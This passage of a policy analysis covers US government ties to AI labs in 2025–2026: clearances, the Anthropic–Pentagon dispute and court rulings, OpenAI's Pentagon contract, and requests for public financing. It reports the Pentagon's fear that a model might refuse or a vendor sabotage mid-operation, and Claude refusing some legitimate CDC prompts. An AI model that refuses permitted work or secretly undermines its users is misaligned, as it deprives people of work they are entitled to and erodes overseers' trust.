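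The plan matched Anthropic's proposals less closely than this suggests. The new center would serve the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, whereas Anthropic had wanted a channel between AI labs and spy agencies. None of the plan's security provisions promised faster facility clearances. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the plan is not formally binding, so agencies could ignore it.

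The plan handled security standards similarly. It called for standards for high-security military and intelligence AI data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Anthropic had wanted standards for the clusters on which labs train and run their models, with federal contracts as the incentive to meet them. A thief after a new model would probably try the lab's own cluster first, because the model is there months before any government copy exists.

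The plan also recommended agreements that neither lab had requested, which would give the Defense Department priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency. Signing them in advance would spare officials an argument over how far the Defense Production Act extends.

In at least one clear case, the government shared knowledge that a lab could not easily get elsewhere. In August 2025 Anthropic said that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, had built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A lab can't build a good filter for weapons secrets by itself, because it isn't supposed to know them. In early tests the filter was right about 96 percent of the time.

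Threat intelligence is harder to assess because successful sharing would be secret. Public evidence suggests that sharing was still patchy in 2026. On 15 July, the White House said it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The same day, Hersman was still arguing for an AI threat fusion center, where analysts would combine what different organizations know, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026).

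A report published that August urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services, led by Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But CISA had no part in the AI task force that Trump formed in October. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The action plan had put Homeland Security in charge of sharing threat information with those operators.

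The labs had asked for a two-way exchange with the intelligence agencies, but the agencies' access to the labs' models was easier to arrange and was growing faster. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director would not say which companies had joined the voluntary testing program.

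Cooperation with allies fared worse. Anthropic had wanted the Five Eyes included, but in September the White House requested that new models be kept from British testers. The reason quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies".

Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that the labs were also recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. Former officers know how foreign services operate, and some can regain their clearances quickly. A lab might hire them because government warnings are too few, or because it needs people who can act on the warnings it gets.

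### Who ends up with control

OpenAI described its national laboratories deal as part of a long tradition of government working with private industry. That tradition gives some support to the idea that a company can keep secrets for the state and still run itself. Lockheed Martin, for example, has done classified work for decades and still belongs to private shareholders. But it earns most of its revenue from the US government, which can therefore control the company largely through its purchases. The AI labs earn most of their revenue elsewhere, so a lab can afford to walk away from classified work as long as that work remains a small part of its business.

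Clearances nonetheless give officials several ways to put pressure on a lab. They can refuse or withdraw an employee's clearance, and courts seldom question these decisions because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. A lab with a few dozen cleared engineers can manage without one of them, but classification of frontier research itself would be much more serious because the lab could no longer let many of its foreign researchers do their jobs.

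Investors may be a more immediate problem. The labs need enormous sums, and some of the money comes from abroad, so officials could make a lab choose between a foreign shareholder's board seat and its classified contracts. Companies often solve this by putting secret work into a separate subsidiary. BAE Systems, a British arms company, works for the Pentagon through an American subsidiary that has its own board. A lab could separate its staff and contracts in the same way, but its subsidiary would still depend on models that the parent trains, which gives officials a reason to examine the parent too.

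Secrecy agreements cover what the government tells a lab and what the lab does with that information, so the lab can normally still publish its own research. The main exception is nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design them is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company works it out on its own. A lab whose commercial model became good at warhead design might not be legally allowed to release it, even if the lab had never done classified work.

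Secrecy can also suit the labs. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using contract records that The Intercept had to sue to get. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing models favor large companies, which have read them, over open-source developers, most of whom have not. Facility clearances also favor large companies, because a start-up unknown to any agency will have trouble finding a sponsor.

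Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence so far of who depends on whom. In February, when Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, officials threatened to cut Anthropic off and make the military's vendors do the same. Being the only supplier didn't protect Anthropic from the threat, but it made the threat slow to carry out. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, in a few tightly controlled places on top of existing software. Even so, the department still had classified work to move off Claude in September, about seven months after the threat. Replacing a model that runs whole tasks by itself would presumably take longer.

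The dispute also hurt the government. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*), while the Five Eyes were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defenses against them. But by then the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies. Anthropic had been hard to replace only while its competitors stayed out, as the bargaining model would predict.

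The government's most damaging action against Anthropic that year was the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order was an export control, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, and was unrelated to clearances. Officials could have issued the same order to a lab that had never handled classified documents. A lab that refused secret work would avoid having its staff and investors vetted, but refusing would not protect its commercial business from the state.

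## Government contracts and limits on military use

A sales contract is the most ordinary way to bind the government to a promise. An agency that buys access to a model accepts conditions on how its staff may use it, and those conditions can cover matters Congress has not legislated on. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

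### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted as sellers

In March 2025, Lehane told the White House that federal employees were largely unable to use AI, especially in national security. He put much of the blame on FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud software before agencies may use it. Approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and Lehane saw no clear evidence that the longer process made government data safer.

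Lehane wanted a faster route for AI tools that met certain criteria. A company might qualify by being incorporated in the United States, passing a commercial security audit and fixing any weaknesses that outside testers had recently found. He also suggested that its model should rank in the top 20 on a recognized test of ability. Such rankings don't measure security, and requiring a high one would have favored the leading labs over smaller vendors.

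Agencies could meanwhile get a temporary waiver to try new tools on real data, which Lehane expected would give them access about 12 months sooner. He also asked them to use flexible purchasing methods to buy directly from the labs, and "not just their legacy IT providers". One such method, the "other transaction" agreement, is exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so the two sides can negotiate nearly all of its terms. A lab that sells directly also has more control, because it doesn't depend on another company to pass on its conditions.

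Anthropic asked for even wider use of AI, proposing that the administration find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. This would cover nearly every office job in the government. Anthropic wanted the president's budget to include money for large AI purchases, and suggested starting with big programs such as tax processing and veterans' health care. Under the proposal, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would fully use their existing purchasing powers while a joint working group recommended changes to the purchasing regulations.

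Any company selling software might have made these requests. Neither lab asked the government to accept limits on how it used AI. Lehane listed "preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens" among OpenAI's principles for democratic AI, but he didn't propose putting it in a contract.

### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded agreements with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered work across the whole department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

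The ceiling on OpenAI's award is the most the government might spend, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at signing. The award was an "other transaction" agreement, as Lehane had wanted, although the Pentagon had been using such agreements with technology companies for years.

Civilian agencies got their offers through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government.

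| Lab | Defense award, 2025 | Offer to civilian agencies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June, up to $200 million | August, ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year |
| Anthropic | July, up to $200 million | August, Claude for $1, open to all three branches of government |
| Google | July, up to $200 million | August, Gemini for 47 cents per agency |
| xAI | July, up to $200 million | September, Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months |

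These prices could not have covered the cost of running the models. The labs presumably hoped that agencies would build their work around the tools and later pay full price.

Security approval also sped up, at least for some products. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, and in August the GSA promised to prioritize AI services for FedRAMP approval. Within six months, the labs had received much of what they had asked for as sellers.

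The government also began using contracts to change the models. On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies had to write the standards into their contracts and could make a vendor that violated them pay for the removal of its model.

### How a usage policy becomes a contract term

A usage policy is a list of things that customers agree not to do with a model. Anthropic also trains Claude to behave safely, and on the commercial version it runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has much weaker monitoring. Its software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

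Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in San Francisco, found that the remaining restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

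In practice, the customer decides whether it is breaking the policy. An officer or military lawyer judges whether a planned use is allowed, and the supplier learns of it only if someone discloses it. If the supplier objects, an ordinary federal contract requires it to keep working during the dispute. A government contracting officer makes the first decision, and the supplier can then appeal to a special board or court, which usually awards money rather than ordering the agency to stop. The government can also end most contracts at any time for its own convenience.

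Anthropic's position was weaker still, because it supplied the military largely through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If the military had broken that policy, Anthropic's claim would probably have been against a business partner such as Palantir.

A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask, and the Pentagon took one such question as a threat. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled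 the negotiations, wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Exceptions to the limits were another problem. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's complaint is understandable. A limit with no exceptions might fail in an emergency nobody foresaw, but if the supplier has to approve each exception, a company executive could end up deciding whether a mission goes ahead.

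### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

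Amodei and Michael then exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can legally buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. His objection on weapons was mainly practical, since Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it thought Anthropic was the wrong one.

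On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. The order required all companies to accept a term that the Pentagon had been negotiating with one, and made it harder for Michael to offer Anthropic an exception.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to give in. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile,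 since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced a company such as Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and is one of Anthropic's main investors, to choose between the military and Anthropic.

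Agencies complied quickly. The GSA suspended Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear filter, issued stop-work orders. Any habits the $1 subscriptions had created were evidently too weak to make civilian agencies resist.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

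Yet the government still wanted to use Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA had begun to use it.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one designation rested on a 2011 law about defense systems, and Anthropic could contest it in a federal trial court, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The other rested on a 2018 law that covers purchasing across the government, and challenges to designations under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

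| | 2011 defense law | 2018 purchasing law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Among other things, manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

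The early court rulings were mixed for Anthropic. On 26 March, Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2011 law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. MeriTalk reports that the rulings left Anthropic unable to get Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies.

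In her final ruling in August, Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael had written that Anthropic became a greater risk when it grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had also worked under the same usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance during that time.

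The technical case against Anthropic had mostly failed by then. Michael originally warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the Pentagon's copies of Claude do not change after installation, and Anthropic cannot access them. The government stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that other suppliers could try the same thing.

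She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required, such as explaining why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were irrelevant. Anthropic could not change an installed copy of Claude, but it trained its values into each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

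Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, noting that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She took this to mean that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and enforced them honestly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

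The two laws define the risk differently, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other on that point, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2011 law. Their main conflict is over why the government acted. The majority's account fits Hegseth's ultimatum, which concerned only a contract term. Lin's account better explains why the government went so far beyond ending the contract, and why Michael was still trying to close a deal with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat. The government also weakened its case by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the term might not have been enough.

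On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the 2018 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' commercial operations.

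### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the issues over which Anthropic had just lost its government business. OpenAI published excerpts from the contract. After critics called the surveillance terms too weak, it negotiated changes within days.

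| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, from the published excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The customer follows Anthropic's usage policy | The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Compliance with existing surveillance law; the revision also rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
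| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical enforcement | None once the model is installed | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and cleared OpenAI staff take part |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons limits differ more than they appear to. Anthropic's applied regardless of what the law allowed, while OpenAI's applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The main Pentagon directive on the subject requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and a special review before the military develops or fields certain systems, but it doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that its contract preserves the rules as they stood at signing, and the excerpts do cite the directive by date. But the limit refers to law,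 regulation and policy without a date, so a later defense secretary could argue that loosening the policy also loosens the limit.

The revised agreement is much stronger on surveillance. It addresses commercially purchased data, which was one of the main gaps in existing law. The word "intentional" still leaves room for argument, because a system used to look for foreign spies could collect a great deal of information about Americans without anyone intending it.

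In a message to employees that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". This seems unfair in one respect, because OpenAI's safeguards could block a request, while Anthropic's usage policy could not. But it is unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards would do so, since the Pentagon has asked the company for models that rarely refuse requests.

OpenAI's technical control also makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look inconsistent. Michael mainly feared that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do this, but a company that runs its own safeguards in the cloud might be able to. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful military request, that would fit the D.C. Circuit's idea of manipulating a product to deny its function at least as well as Anthropic's usage policy did. The Pentagon still accepted the safeguards,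 probably because OpenAI had agreed to the general rule of lawful use and Anthropic had not.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected officials and the law, not software vendors, should set the limits on military force. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a company impose the two limits, which would have ruled out little that it wanted to do if Parnell was right.

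Officials also had a practical worry that commanders could not rely on a model trained to avoid certain uses, because it might refuse a task it mistook for one of them. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The CDC, the federal public health agency, had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix it.

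Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects when a company supplies something essential to a mission and keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It was selling a product with two conditions, and the Pentagon could buy a different product. Anthropic argued that the limits came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and that the Pentagon could not easily get this knowledge elsewhere.

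Much of the industry supported Anthropic, even though its competitors stood to gain. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, trade associations, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. The only outside brief listed for the government was Thayer's.

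The government is right that a vendor should not have the final say on national defense, and a military that depended on a single supplier with strong views would have a problem. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with and both courts agreed the Pentagon could do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Lin wrote in March that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude". The government's argument does not justify banning Claude from the Treasury or telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

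"All lawful uses" is also a less neutral standard than it sounds. Government lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the military can change some of the relevant rules itself. A company that accepts the standard is trusting the lawyers of the current administration and every later one. But a company's usage policy has no democratic authority, and few people would want a less scrupulous lab to decide which wars its customers could fight. Congress could settle much of this by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would give labs less reason to write their own limits into contracts.

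### What two years of cooperation protected

Anthropic was an unusually cooperative supplier and went through 18 months of vetting for its facility clearance. In return, the Pentagon accepted the company's limits on military use for about two years. Hegseth still threatened the company, while praising its product, and announced its punishment three days later.

The limits worked to the extent that Anthropic never had to supply Claude without them, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. But a limit in one company's contract covers only that company's product. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic's terms could not stop it from using their AI for the purposes Anthropic had prohibited.

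The contract gave Anthropic little protection. Anthropic could have asked for a *Winstar*-style compensation clause, but the damages might have been small compared with the billions of dollars it feared losing elsewhere. In court, it relied on laws that protect free speech and fair procedure, which a company with no history of cooperation could also have invoked.

Cooperation did help Anthropic by creating a record of clearance, security approvals and praise from government customers. Lin relied on that record to conclude that the Pentagon's sudden fear of sabotage was a pretext. A company that had not worked closely with the government would have had less evidence to give her. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, gave much more weight to the government's prediction of future risk than to its past satisfaction.

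If the September ruling stands, a lab that refuses a term will risk more than losing the sale. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the government may also designate it a security risk, and other companies may then avoid it as a precaution. Lawyers at Blank Rome have already advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A lab that foresees this will probably tie its limits to existing law, as OpenAI did, or leave them out.

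## Public finance and government shareholdings

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pay for the data centers they want out of sales, so both depend on lenders and new shareholders. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to help lower the cost of this financing. By mid-2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the government a stake in the company. The request and the possible stake are connected because a government that takes on some of a company's risk can reasonably ask for some of its profit.

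### Requests for money and electricity in March 2025

In OpenAI's AI Action Plan submission, Lehane wrote that data centers are especially hard to finance for newcomers competing with the big cloud companies. Google and Meta can pay for much of their construction out of advertising profits, and OpenAI has nothing similar. Lehane backed three kinds of help:

- investment vehicles such as a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns
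- government guarantees and offtake, meaning an advance promise to buy output, in this case computing power
- tax credits, loans and other "credit enhancement", a term for anything that makes lenders more confident of getting their money back

He presented all of these as solutions the administration had already proposed, which was tactful and, at least for the fund, true. In February 2025 Trump had ordered Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to plan one within 90 days, according to the Cato Institute. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that officials dropped the idea later that year because they worried about the national debt.

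OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to treat orders for data centers' gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear as "rated orders", which go to the front of the queue. This costs the Treasury almost nothing, but it doesn't produce any more transformers, so a utility replacing storm-damaged equipment might wait longer. Hegseth threatened to use the same part of the act against Anthropic.

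Anthropic's main request in this area was for electricity. In its submission, it asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and estimated that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by then. It wanted faster permits, faster approval of transmission lines, and federal land where companies could build power plants next to data centers. The target, to be met in less than three years, was about equal to the 51 gigawatts of capacity that the whole country added in 2024, according to a figure OpenAI later cited.

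Permits and land cost taxpayers much less than loans or tax credits and don't give the government a financial claim on a lab, but they let officials decide when a project can start. On federal land, the government also becomes the landlord.

Trump granted some of this quickly, at least on paper. On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, he signed an order to speed up permits for large data centers and open federal land to them. The order also required the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. The list is close to Lehane's. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so any support had to come from funds Congress had already provided.

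### How public support lowers a builder's costs

The forms of support that OpenAI requested differ a good deal in what the government gets back.

| Support | How it lowers the builder's cost | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Lenders charge less and lend more against the same project | Perhaps a fee and, after a default, the lender's claim on the assets |
| Direct loan | The government charges less than a private lender would | Repayment with interest, and conditions while the debt lasts |
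| Offtake | Lenders can count on a reliable customer | Computing power, at a price that may turn out to be too high |
| Tax credit | The Treasury covers part of the construction cost | Almost no continuing claim |
| Investment by a sovereign wealth fund | The company gets money it never has to repay | Shares, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Rated orders | Equipment arrives sooner, so the project earns money sooner | No financial claim |

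Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of it. If lenders charge 9 percent, the interest is $720 million a year. With a federal guarantee they might charge 5 percent, which would save the company $320 million a year. They might also lend $9 billion, so the company would put in $1 billion of its own money instead of $2 billion.

The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the company repays. If it defaults while it still owes $8 billion, and the data center sells for $3 billion because its chips are out of date, taxpayers lose $5 billion. Federal agencies must record the expected loss when they issue a guarantee. With a 10 percent chance of this default, the recorded cost would be about $500 million, so a guarantee can look cheap in the budget for years.

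The danger of offtake for taxpayers is that prices will fall. Lehane wrote in the submission requesting offtake that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Some of that decline comes from better software, which would also benefit a government that had bought raw computing power. But a fixed price that seemed fair in 2025 could be well above the market price by 2028.

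A company that wants public money without public oversight should prefer a tax credit, which it never has to repay and which gives the government no say in how the company is run. Grants and loans are riskier because officials can reopen the terms. In August 2025 the administration converted grants that Intel was due under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, into 9.9 percent of the company at $20.47 a share. A month later the Energy Department obtained rights to 5 percent of Lithium Americas, a mining company, while renegotiating a loan.

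### The October letter and the "backstop" dispute

Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October 2025, in a letter to Michael Kratsios, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight times what the United States added. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what the United States was building for all purposes.

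OpenAI's letter was more specific about money than the March submission. Lehane wanted Congress to widen a tax credit for chip factories to cover their suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. He asked for grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially in markets that he thought China was distorting, such as copper and rare earths. He also proposed a strategic reserve of raw materials, like the one for petroleum, and cited the government's equity investment in MP Materials as a useful step.

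As OpenAI's contribution in return, Lehane pointed to six sites of Stargate, its data center venture, with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. He also promised worker training, including helping 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030. OpenAI was already planning most of this for its own business, so it was giving up little.

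The tax credit would have been worth the most to OpenAI. Congress had raised it to 35 percent that July. If it had covered all $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged for Stargate, the Treasury would have paid $175 billion.

Few people noticed the letter until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November. She said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She described a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. Many listeners took this as a request for a bailout in advance. That evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word had muddied her point about government and industry each playing their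 part.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. In bargaining terms, he was telling OpenAI that the government could do without it.

Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He also suggested that governments might build and own data centers, in which case they should keep the profits. People were asking about a bailout because OpenAI's commitments far exceeded its revenue. Altman put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized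 revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

His denial fits the October letter, in which Lehane requested guarantees for manufacturers but not for data centers. It fits the March submission less well, because Lehane had backed guarantees and credit enhancement there as ways to get capital into AI infrastructure generally. A guarantee for a transformer or chip factory would also help OpenAI indirectly, by lowering the price of what it buys or speeding up delivery.

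The denial also didn't cover the tax credit, which was in a letter OpenAI had already published. The public argument was about the word "backstop", but the credit would be the larger subsidy. For the $10 billion data center in the example above, a 35 percent credit would be worth $3.5 billion, more than the guarantee would save in ten years.

### From a wealth fund to an offer of shares

Altman raised the idea of government ownership long before the backstop dispute. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, citing people familiar with the talks, says he pitched it directly to Trump in early 2025 and returned to it periodically with senior officials. OpenAI's March submission mentioned a sovereign wealth fund only as a source of capital.

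OpenAI followed with a public version in April 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One proposal was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI creates. The fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay its returns to citizens.

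OpenAI left open who would pay for the fund, as The Decoder pointed out. Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake* describes it as a fund of donated equity, but the passage that NOTUS quotes says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to seed it. If labs donate shares, their owners pay, but if the government buys the shares with tax money, the fund becomes another large investor in AI and helps support the labs' share prices.

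Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* that some critics saw OpenAI's whole paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI had also called for higher taxes on large capital gains and on sustained AI profits, which would cost its owners money but would not restrict what the company builds.

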